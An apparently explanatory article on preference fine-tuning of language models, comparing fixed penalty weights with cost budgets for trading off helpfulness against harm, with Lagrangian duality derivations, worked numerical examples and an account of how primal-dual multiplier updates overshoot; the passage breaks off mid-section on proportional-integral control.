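# Fixed penalty weights and cost budgets in preference fine-tuning

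## What is a penalty weight, and what is a cost budget?

In preference fine-tuning, developers train a language model to give responses that people prefer. People want responses to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals conflict for some requests, so developers who score helpfulness and harm separately need a rule for combining the scores. They can multiply the harm score by a fixed number, the penalty weight, and subtract the result from the helpfulness score. Or they can set a cost budget, which is a limit on the average harm score, and train the model to be as helpful as possible within that limit.

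### How preference fine-tuning works

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), such a model completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Several later stages of training turn the text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer questions in the expected format. Preference fine-tuning moves its answers towards the ones people like better, and a newer kind of training rewards correct answers in domains where correctness can be verified. The dominant method for preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

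RLHF begins with comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, without having to put a number on either. Developers then use a large set of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r, for how good the response is. The usual assumption, which goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's work on paired comparisons in 1952, ties the scores to the choices like this:

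P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning on its own.

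The last step trains the language model itself. At this point it is usual to speak of the model as a policy, a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The trouble is that the reward model only approximates human judgment. As Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note, maximising its score directly tends to make the responses worse. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from the reference model, the version that existed before this stage:

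maximise E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here E is an average over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are improbable under the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

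### One request, three replies

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's models handled a request for the battery type, wiring and current needed to light a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. A fireworks technician might ask this, and so might someone building a bomb. The o3 model supplied the figures. When the researchers asked for the same information in words that sounded more malicious, o3 refused in one sentence. GPT-5, after a different kind of safety training, withheld the figures but pointed to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

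So there are at least three replies to choose from: a full answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal. For the person asking, the full answer is the most helpful and the bare refusal the least. Ranked by harm, the order is the same, with the full answer at the top, and this is the whole difficulty. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the replies get these scores, where a higher c means more harm and anything above zero counts as unsafe:

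| Reply | Helpfulness, r | Harm, c |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 2 |
| Safe partial answer | 2 | −1 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 |

A rater who has to say which reply is better overall must decide privately how to weigh the conflicting goals, and the reward model then learns a blend of many raters' decisions.

### Separate labels and the cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first labelled each prompt and response as safe or unsafe, checking for 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the fireworks request, a worker could rank the full answer as both more helpful and more harmful, without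 deciding which mattered more.

Separating the questions made the workers somewhat more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgments. The list of 14 categories is also a choice, and another developer might well have left out "Controversial Topics, Politics".

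The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm data train a cost model, which returns the score c, and here rankings alone are not enough. They can teach a model that the full answer is worse than the partial one, but they cannot tell it whether either of them is acceptable, since only gaps between scores matter. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second part to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful one, the loss is

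−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(y₂))

with s equal to +1 for a response that the workers labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The ranking term pushes the cost of y₁ above the cost of y₂. The two classification terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

The choice of zero can be justified with a hypothetical response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a response y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(c(y) − 0) = σ(c(y)). The classification terms therefore amount to extra comparisons, in which every unsafe response is more harmful than y₀ and every safe response is less harmful, and nobody has to write y₀ to make them.

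On test data, the sign of the cost matched the workers' label for 95.6% of responses in the first of three training rounds, and for about 85% in the later two. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the design is at fault. The partial answer and the refusal are both safe, yet the ranking term still raises the partial answer's cost because it is the more harmful of the two. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so they argue that ranking can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above zero. That counting looks doubtful. Each comparison in the loss above includes the labels of both responses, so the label terms grow in step with the ranking terms.

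The cost model does make errors, though. Pandit and colleagues show it giving a score of 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to a harmless reply that tells a novelist to have a character call a locksmith.

Chittepu and colleagues drop the classification terms and train their cost model only on rankings, so nothing in the loss makes a cost of zero mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### The two problems side by side

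With r and c in hand, the two rules are short to write down.

| | Penalty weight | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | maximise E[r − νc] − β · KL | maximise E[r] − β · KL, subject to E[c] ≤ b |
| The developer sets | ν | b |
| Units of that number | points of reward per point of cost | points of cost |
| Training settles | the average cost | the coefficient on the cost |

If the fireworks request is the only prompt and we ignore the KL penalty, then under a penalty weight ν the full answer earns 3 − 2ν, the partial answer 2 + ν and the refusal 3ν. The full answer wins when ν is below 1/3, the partial answer wins when ν is between 1/3 and 1, and the refusal wins when ν is above 1. A developer could not have guessed these thresholds from the meaning of ν, because they depend entirely on how the two models scored the replies.

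Under a budget of b = −1, the best policy always gives the partial answer. Under b = 0, it gives the full answer a third of the time and the partial answer otherwise, since the two costs average to zero. The budget applies only to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still give some unsafe replies if safe replies offset their cost.

Dai and colleagues began with a stricter rule, that every response have a cost of at most zero, but gave it up as too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason: a neural network would have to keep the cost of every possible response within the limit. Limiting the average cost has since become standard, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still states the problem that way. Because a limit on the average is weaker,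 developers can compensate by setting the budget below zero. Dai and colleagues used b = 0 in their first round and b = −3 in the other two. Under the cost model's formula, a response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being more harmful than the borderline response.

### Who chooses what

A penalty weight is an exchange rate between reward and cost. Setting the weight ν to 2 means that the developer will give up two points of reward to avoid one point of cost. Each kind of point means little outside the model that produces it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) write in *Position* that "a coefficient has no meaning on its own". Dai and colleagues tried seven values of ν, from 0.01 to 100, for the fixed-weight baseline they compared with their own method.

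A budget has the same units as the cost. Ramirez and colleagues consider this a large advantage because the budget then describes the desired outcome. The size of the advantage depends on the cost. If c is an indicator cost, 1 when a response breaks a stated rule and 0 when it does not, then b = 0.02 means that at most 2% of responses may break the rule, and anyone can judge whether that limit is acceptable. A budget of −3 on a learned score is much harder to interpret.

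Before setting a penalty weight or a cost budget, developers decide which harms count, who labels them and which prompts the average covers. Adding hostile prompts can raise a policy's average cost even if the policy hasn't changed. Dai and colleagues changed their mix of prompts between rounds and trained a new cost model each time, so −3 in round two and −3 in round three may not represent equally harmful behaviour.

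### Where the budget came from

The idea of a budget is much older than language models. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts, moves between states and collects rewards. Eitan Altman's work on constrained Markov decision processes (1999) adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who wanted robots to learn by trial and error without hurting anyone, adopted this framework.

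OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for testing such methods, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. A designer can fix the fine before training, but if trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Or the designer can choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it.

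In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons for preferring the threshold. First, a designer can't work out the right penalty weight from a safety requirement before training. Second, safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further doesn't make the system usefully safer. A threshold can mark that point, whereas a fixed penalty weight keeps rewarding reductions beyond it. The same happens in the fireworks example, where a large enough ν makes the policy replace a safe, useful reply with a refusal whose only advantage is being even safer.

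Ray and colleagues also addressed an objection that carries over to language models, which is that someone still has to specify the cost, and if they get it wrong, a constraint only moves the problem elsewhere. They answered that developers could learn costs from human data, as they already did rewards. That is a fair reply to the charge that constraints are incompatible with learning from people, but the learned cost can still be wrong. OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences as an open problem, and four years later Safe RLHF combined them. The drawback is that Safe RLHF's threshold applies to a neural network's estimate of harm, whereas Safety Gym's costs, by default, simply recorded whether the robot had done something unsafe.

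### A limit and a moving coefficient are separate choices

In the car example, the designer states a limit and lets the fine change during training. Developers can do either without the other.

| | Coefficient stays fixed | Coefficient moves during training |
|---|---|---|
| **No stated limit** | penalty weight | weights that follow training statistics |
| **Stated limit** | rectified penalty | primal-dual training |

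Plain penalty weights are the common case. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed weighted sums as the prevailing practice when developers train a language model on several rewards at once. Its own method adjusts the weights at each step, giving more weight to objectives whose scores vary more within the current batch, relative to their mean. This is meant to make learning efficient, on the theory that the model has little left to learn from scores that have become uniform. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also shifts effort during training towards the objectives with the most room for improvement. Neither method specifies how much harm is acceptable. If every response in a batch gets the same score on one objective while scores on others still vary, *SAW* gives that objective no weight, whether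 the shared score is good or terrible.

Safe RLHF combines a budget with a changing coefficient, the multiplier λ, which rises when the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. Pandit and colleagues also set a budget, but they fix the coefficient and penalize the policy only for the part of the average cost above the budget. Safe RLHF therefore differs from a plain penalty weight in two ways, the budget and the changing coefficient, and a difference in results could come from either.

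Developers have faced the same choice with the KL penalty. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first researchers to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the divergence and used a controller to adjust β to reach it. Later developers mostly went back to a small fixed β, and some recipes from 2026 drop the penalty altogether. This is weak evidence about harm budgets, because people outside laboratories care far more about how often a policy does harm than about how far it has drifted from its reference model.

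Some training rewards don't fit into the table. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues scored helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two scores. A clearly unsafe reply gets zero reward, however helpful it is, and a refusal that offers good alternatives can still get a high reward. The reward lost through a lapse in safety therefore depends on how helpful the reply would have been, and no one sets a limit on how unsafe replies can be on average.

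## When do a weight and a budget give the same model?

A penalty weight and a cost budget often lead to the same policy. If training can choose among all possible policies, and at least one of them keeps its average cost strictly below the budget, then some fixed weight has the same best policy as the budget. When a developer fine-tunes a neural network, training can only choose among the policies that the network can represent, and there may be no such weight.

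### The best policy for a given coefficient

Both problems fit into one expression, the Lagrangian, where π is the policy and λ is a coefficient of zero or more:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ(b − E[c])

The last term is positive when the average cost is under the budget and negative when it is over. For a fixed λ, λb is the same for every policy, so maximising L is equivalent to maximising E[r − λc] − β · KL, which is the penalty-weight problem with ν = λ.

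That problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define a policy π_λ by

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) − λc(y) = β log(π_λ(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z(λ)

If we substitute this into the objective, then for any policy π

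E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(λ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_λ is the unique best policy. With many prompts, the same formula applies to each, with the same λ.

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the penalised score r − λc, then rescales the results to sum to one. If one response scores β points higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. A response that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever the weight, so "all possible policies" means all policies that keep to responses the reference model might give. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) and *One-Shot Safety Alignment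 for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) both build training methods on this formula.

In the fireworks example, a budget of zero required a particular mixture of full and partial answers. Without the KL penalty, no weight makes that mixture the only optimum. At ν = 1/3 the two answers tie, so every mixture of them earns the same score, including mixtures that break the budget. The KL penalty removes such ties by making the optimal policy π_λ unique.

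Every weight has a matching budget. Suppose a developer trains with a weight ν, finds the best policy and measures its average cost, b. No other policy with an average cost of at most b can do better on reward minus the KL penalty, because it would then also beat the first policy on the penalised objective. The first policy is therefore also the best one within a budget of b. This argument works for any set of policies, including those a network can represent, as long as training finds the best one in the set. Whether every budget has a matching weight is a harder question.

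### The dual function

For each λ, the highest value that L can reach is

g(λ) = β E[log Z(λ)] + λb

where E averages over prompts. This is the dual function. For any policy within the budget, the term λ(b − E[c]) is zero or positive, so L is at least as large as the policy's reward minus its KL penalty. Since g(λ) is the highest L of all, it is a ceiling on what any policy within the budget can achieve. Every λ gives a ceiling, and the lowest one is the most informative.

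To find the lowest ceiling we need the slope of g. Raising λ changes exp((r − λc)/β) at a rate of −c/β times its current value. Summing over responses and dividing by Z(λ) turns this into an average under π_λ, and the β outside the logarithm cancels the one inside. The result is

g′(λ) = b − E[c]

where the average cost is that of π_λ. The slope of the dual function is therefore the slack. Differentiating again gives the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so g curves upwards and, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* points out, the average cost never rises as λ rises.

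Suppose the slope is zero at some λ*. The policy π_λ* then has an average cost of exactly b, so the budget term in L vanishes and the policy's reward minus its KL penalty equals g(λ*). That value is the ceiling, so no policy within the budget can do better. The same policy therefore solves both "maximise reward subject to b" and "maximise reward minus λ* times cost". Strong duality holds when the lowest ceiling equals the best value that a policy within the budget can achieve.

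The number λ* also measures the effect of relaxing the budget. If the developer relaxes it by a small amount δ, the best achievable reward, net of the KL penalty, rises by about λ*δ.

### Three answers worked by hand

Another invented example has one prompt, three possible replies and β = 1. The unsafe answer has r = 2 and c = 3, the partial answer has r = 1 and c = −1, and the refusal has r = −1 and c = −3. The reference model gives these replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order.

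At λ = 1 the penalised scores r − λc are −1, 2 and 2. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its score gives 0.184, 2.217 and 1.478, which add up to 3.878. Dividing by that total gives a policy with 4.7% unsafe answers, 57.2% partial answers and 38.1% refusals. Its average cost is 3 × 0.047 − 0.572 − 3 × 0.381, or about −1.57. The calculation is the same for other values of λ. The last column gives the dual function for a budget of −1.

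| λ | Unsafe answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average cost | Average reward | g(λ) for b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 17.8% | 1.6% | 2.19 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 33.0% | 53.8% | 13.2% | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| 0.77 | 12.9% | 61.4% | 25.7% | −1.00 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 57.2% | 38.1% | −1.57 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 16.9% | 83.1% | −2.66 | −0.66 | 1.58 |

For a budget of −1, we can find λ* exactly. The partial answer has a cost of −1, so the whole policy averages −1 only if the unsafe answers and refusals together also average −1, which happens when refusals are twice as common as unsafe answers. The formula gives the ratio of refusals to unsafe answers as 0.4 · exp(6λ − 3). Setting this equal to 2 gives λ* = (3 + ln 5)/6, or about 0.77. The policy's average reward is 0.614 and its KL penalty is 0.330, which leaves 0.284. This is also the value of g(λ*),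 so the ceiling and the best achievable result are equal.

The effect of raising the weight λ depends on its starting value. Moving λ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the average cost by more than two points and mostly replaces unsafe answers with partial ones. Moving it from 1 to 2 cuts the average cost by about one point and more than doubles the refusals. The average cost falls faster when the costs of the replies vary more. Around λ = 0.77, their variance is about 3.1, so raising λ by 0.1 lowers the average cost by roughly 0.3. At λ = 2, most replies are refusals and the variance is only about 0.6, so the same increase lowers the average by about 0.06.

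A developer who wants an average cost of −1 but guesses a weight of 1 therefore gets the solution for a budget of −1.57 instead. The refusal rate is then 38%, when 26% would have met the intended budget.

Trained language models show the same downward curve. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without reinforcement learning. Ordinary DPO, which has no cost term, gave an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. With λ = 0.4 the reward was 4.26 and the cost −0.58, and with λ = 1 they were 2.90 and −9.47. The budget was zero, so a weight of 0.4 brought the average cost close to the budget, while a weight of 1 reduced harm much further than the budget required and lowered the reward by another 1.36 points.

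*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method that samples several replies from a frozen model and keeps the one with the highest r − λc. In tests on two models of about 3 billion parameters, the average cost exceeded the limit when the weight was below the calculated λ*. Weights above λ* met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For the Llama model, λ* was 0.6.

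### Which budgets have a matching weight

In the three-answer example, the average cost falls smoothly from 2.19 towards −3 as λ grows, so every budget strictly between those two values has exactly one matching weight. A budget above 2.19 doesn't bind because the policy trained without a penalty already meets it, so λ* = 0.

No finite weight matches a budget of exactly −3. Only the policy that always refuses meets that budget, and every finite weight leaves some probability on the other two replies because an exponential is never zero. A large enough weight brings the average cost as close to −3 as one likes, but never to −3 itself. No policy meets a budget below −3.

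This is why the proofs assume that some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The condition will usually hold for a language model, because the model can nearly always refuse, and refusals usually get a low cost. It could fail if a developer sets a very strict budget and the cost model assigns high costs even to refusals on many prompts.

Huang and colleagues also work out when the matching weight is unique. With one budget, it is unique unless the cost depends only on the prompt. In that unusual case, choosing different responses can't change the average cost, so the weight has no effect.

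### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should not count on this equivalence in deep learning, and they have an example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, in which it breaks down completely. Choose a number x between 0 and π/2 (here π is the ordinary 3.14…) to

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε

for some limit ε between 0 and 1. Cosine falls across this range and sine rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. If ε is 0.6, then x is about 0.64, and cos x is 0.8.

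Without the limit, the problem is to minimise cos x + ν sin x for a fixed weight ν. This function is concave, meaning its graph arches upwards, so its minimum over the range is always at one end. It equals 1 at x = 0 and ν at x = π/2. If ν is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If ν is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0 but the cosine has its worst value, 1. At ν = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight leads to 0.64.

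Using the correct multiplier doesn't help. For ε = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.75, and the weighted sum has zero slope at x = 0.64, as the theory requires. But the sum there is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25, its highest value in the whole range, so the solution to the constrained problem is the worst choice for the penalised one.

On a graph with cos x on one axis and sin x on the other, the available tradeoffs form a quarter of a circle that bulges away from the origin. Both quantities should be small, so good points lie towards the origin. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line towards the origin, at an angle set by the weight, until it is about to leave the curve. The last point it touches is always one of the two ends. In general, minimising a weighted sum can reach only points on the curve's convex envelope, which is the path of a string pulled tight around the good side of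 the curve. Here the string runs straight between the two ends and touches no other point on the curve.

Ramirez and colleagues show that a weight equal to the Lagrange multiplier recovers the constrained solution when the objective and the constraint are both convex. They add that in other cases, a developer would need to check whether the trade-off curve is non-convex near the chosen limit. That requires knowing the curve there, which means solving the constrained problem first.

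### Mixing policies and mixing parameters

The cosine example is consistent with the proof of strong duality because the two have different variables. In the cosine problem, the answer has to be a single x. Suppose instead that the solver may pick x at random and that the limit applies to the average. Choosing π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4 gives an average sine of 0.6, which meets the limit, and an average cosine of 0.4, which is much better than the 0.8 from the best single x. This mixture lies on the tight string between the two endpoints, and a weight of 1 allows it because both endpoints are minimisers at that weight.

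A language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses, so any two policies can be mixed into a third that follows the first with probability μ and the second otherwise. The mixture's average reward and cost are exactly the weighted averages of theirs, and its KL divergence is at most the weighted average. For every point on the straight line between two policies' tradeoffs, some policy therefore does at least as well, so the curve of best tradeoffs never bends inward.

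Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a more general result for agents that take a long series of actions. For these agents, the expected reward isn't a concave function of the policy, because early actions change which situations the agent meets later. But the frequencies with which the agent is in each state and takes each action can be mixed, which was enough to prove strong duality under Slater's condition with bounded rewards. They concluded that weights and limits trace out the same set of best tradeoffs, though they remarked that the relation between a particular limit and its weight "is not trivial".

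Developers, however, adjust a policy's probabilities only through the parameters of a network, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their probabilities. A network may therefore be able to represent two policies but not their mixture. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the penalised objective is concave over all policies but not over the network's parameters. Liu and colleagues write that the objective is concave in π_θ, where θ stands for the parameters, and infer strong duality. That inference is sound if the variable being optimised is the set of probabilities, but it doesn't follow if the variable is θ.

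A network's own tradeoff curve could therefore have dents. For example, the same parameters in a small model might govern caution about both chemistry and cooking. The model might do well when permissive about both or strict about both, but badly at every setting in between, where it refuses recipes and still answers dangerous questions. If the budget falls in that middle region, the best single network may be one that no weight selects, as in the cosine problem.

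A developer could remove the dent by training two networks and picking one at random for each prompt, which reproduces the mixture exactly. One of the guarantees in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* applies to a policy of this kind, drawn uniformly from all those produced during training. But developers normally deploy a single network, and users might reasonably object to being given the permissive or the strict model at random.

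### How large the gap can be

If a network could imitate every policy perfectly, its parameters would make no difference to the argument. So the gap should depend on how well it can imitate them, and Paternain and colleagues proved a bound of that form. Suppose that for every policy, the network can represent one whose action probabilities differ from it by a total of at most ε in any state (this ε has nothing to do with the limit in the cosine problem). The best value in the dual problem for the network then falls below the best value over all policies by at most

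(B₀ + B · Λ) · ε / (1 − γ)

Here B₀ is the largest size of the main reward, and B is the largest size of the rewards that have limits. Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For example, suppose the reward is at most 2, the cost is at most 3, the multiplier is 1, and there is only one decision, so γ drops out. A network within 0.01 of every policy would then lose at most 0.05 points.

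The bound is proportional to ε and grows with the multiplier, so the error can be larger when the limits are strict. The bound also includes the factor 1/(1 − γ), so small errors can build up over a long response if each word fragment a language model produces counts as a decision.

Paternain and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which they required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. The gap widened when they grouped squares of the map and made the agent behave the same way in every square of a group. With the coarsest grouping, the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

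They also warned that many networks in use approximate policies poorly because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution over actions. Language models are better suited to this because they assign a separate probability to every possible next fragment of text. But the theorem doesn't include a KL penalty, and it takes ε as given.

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for supervised learning. Strong duality can hold over a sufficiently rich set of functions even when the losses are not convex, with a separate error that depends on how closely the parameters can approximate that set. For language models, *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds the gap with the KL penalty included. This bound is again proportional to the network's approximation error, but the bounds on the trained policy's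 reward and constraint errors scale with the square root of the approximation error, so reducing it a hundredfold improves the guarantee on the constraint only tenfold.

All these results concern the best network that the parameters allow, but training may stop at a worse one. Paternain and colleagues add a separate term for that shortfall. Li and colleagues show that their method reaches the exact solution when optimizing over all policies. When the policy is a network, the method reaches only a neighbourhood of that solution, whose size depends on approximation and sampling errors.

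Developers can't use bounds of this kind to work out how big the gap is for a particular model, so experiments matter more. Huang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model produce 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and used the scores of those responses to calculate the weight for each of eight safety targets. The calculation treats the policy itself as the variable and doesn't account for the network's limits. They then fine-tuned the model with each weight. The safety of the trained models followed the predictions closely and nearly met the targets. But *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* reports that models trained with weights calculated in this way fell short of small safety targets and overshot large ones. Neither experiment separates what the network can't represent from what training failed to find, but both suggest that the gap is moderate, unlike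 the total failure in the cosine problem.

In their own experiment, Ramirez and colleagues also found a fixed weight that nearly matched a budget, although the problem is not convex. They trained a small image classifier with a 50% limit on the share of its connections that could be active, and searched for a fixed weight that would meet this limit to within one percentage point. A weight of 0.221 left 50.5% of the connections active. Finding it took seven full training runs.

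## How does training find a policy that meets the budget?

A developer who sets a budget does not know in advance which multiplier will produce a policy that meets it. Primal-dual training starts with a guess and adjusts the multiplier whenever the measured average cost differs from the budget. Some other methods calculate the multiplier before training, while others leave the language model unchanged and use the multiplier to choose among its answers.

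### One step of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues train the policy by repeating five operations:

1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each finished response.
3. The new costs enter a moving average, which serves as the estimate of the policy's average cost.
4. The multiplier rises if this average is above the budget and falls if it is below.
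5. The policy's parameters move towards responses with a high reward and a low cost.

The rule for the multiplier is

ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · J_C

where k counts the updates, α is the step size, and J_C is the moving average of the cost minus the budget. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The extra λ(k) on the right comes from the chain rule: if ln λ changes by a small amount, λJ_C changes by λJ_C times that amount.

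In the first round the budget was 0, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. With some invented costs, five updates look like this:

| Moving average of cost | Change in ln λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.040 | 1.041 |
| 3 | +0.031 | 1.074 |
| 1 | +0.011 | 1.085 |
| −1 | −0.011 | 1.074 |
| −2 | −0.021 | 1.051 |

The multiplier barely changes at these settings. Dai and colleagues raised α to 0.04 for the second and third rounds, which started with λ at 0.5 and 1, respectively.

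Because the change in ln λ is proportional to λ, the multiplier changes faster when it is large than when it is small. If α is 0.01 and the average cost stays two points above the budget, λ takes about 25 updates to go from 1 to 2, another 13 to reach 4 and another 7 to reach 8. If the cost instead stays two points below the budget, λ takes about 50 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5 and another 100 to reach 0.25.

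For the policy update, Dai and colleagues divide the combined loss by 1 + λ. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, the policy then maximises the average of

(r − λc) / (1 + λ)

minus (β/2) · KL. The division turns reward and cost into a weighted average. They count equally at λ = 1, and at λ = 3 the reward counts for only a quarter. Without the division, a large multiplier would also make every policy update larger.

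The KL term keeps a constant strength because half of it goes into the reward and half into the cost before the division by 1 + λ. Multiplying the objective by 1 + λ gives r − λc minus a KL penalty of strength β(1 + λ)/2, which equals β only when λ is 1. With β = 0.1, the value used in all three rounds, a multiplier of 3 gives a KL strength of 0.2. A multiplier from Safe RLHF is therefore not directly comparable with one from a method that holds β fixed.

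### Why the multiplier overshoots

The multiplier λ accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising until the average cost reaches the budget, even if the cost is already falling quickly. By then λ is too high, and the cost falls below the budget. The moving average adds a further delay because it includes responses from earlier versions of the policy.

Li and colleagues give a small example with one prompt and two possible responses. The first response earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model gives it exactly 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. The best policy is the reference model, with λ = 1, because at that value the penalty cancels the first response's advantage.

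The table compares ordinary primal-dual updates with the "optimistic" updates that Li and colleagues propose. Both methods start from the reference model with λ = 0 and use a step size of 0.6 for the policy and the multiplier. The percentages show how often the policy gives the first response.

| Step | Ordinary: first response | Ordinary: λ | Optimistic: first response | Optimistic: λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
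| 0 | 30% | 0.0 | 30% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.5 | 67% | 0.7 |
| 8 | 75% | 1.7 | 48% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 18% | 2.3 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 2% | 1.8 | 15% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1% | 1.1 | 22% | 0.7 |
| 24 | 2% | 0.4 | 36% | 0.8 |
| 28 | 13% | 0.0 | 39% | 1.0 |

With ordinary updates, the multiplier λ passes its correct value of 1 at about step 6, when the policy gives the first response 82% of the time. λ then climbs to 2.3, which drives the probability of the first response almost to zero. After about 30 steps, λ and this probability are close to their starting values and the cycle begins again. A developer who stopped training at step 8 would deploy a policy far over the limit, while stopping at step 20 would result in a needlessly strict policy.

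Li and colleagues explain the problem with a simpler game, in which one player chooses x to make the product xy large and the other chooses y to make it small. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players move at once with step size s, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + s²), which is more than 1, so they spiral outwards. Averaging their positions does lead to the solution, and guarantees for ordinary primal-dual training usually concern such averages, but developers deploy the last policy.

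The order of the updates also affects whether training converges. In the table, as in the equations for Safe RLHF, each update of the policy or the multiplier uses the other's previous value. Close to the solution, the ordinary updates then spiral outwards by about 2% a step. If the multiplier were updated first and the policy update used its new value, the spiral would shrink by about 1.5% a step because of the KL penalty. A slow moving average could undo that improvement.

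### How to damp the swings

Engineers face the same problem with thermostats and cruise control, and a common remedy is proportional-integral control. Write e for the current violation, meaning the average cost minus the budget. A basic multiplier is the integral part alone, a constant times the sum of all past violations. A proportional-integral controller adds a second constant times the current violation:

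λ = K_I · (sum of all violations so far) + K_P · (current violation)

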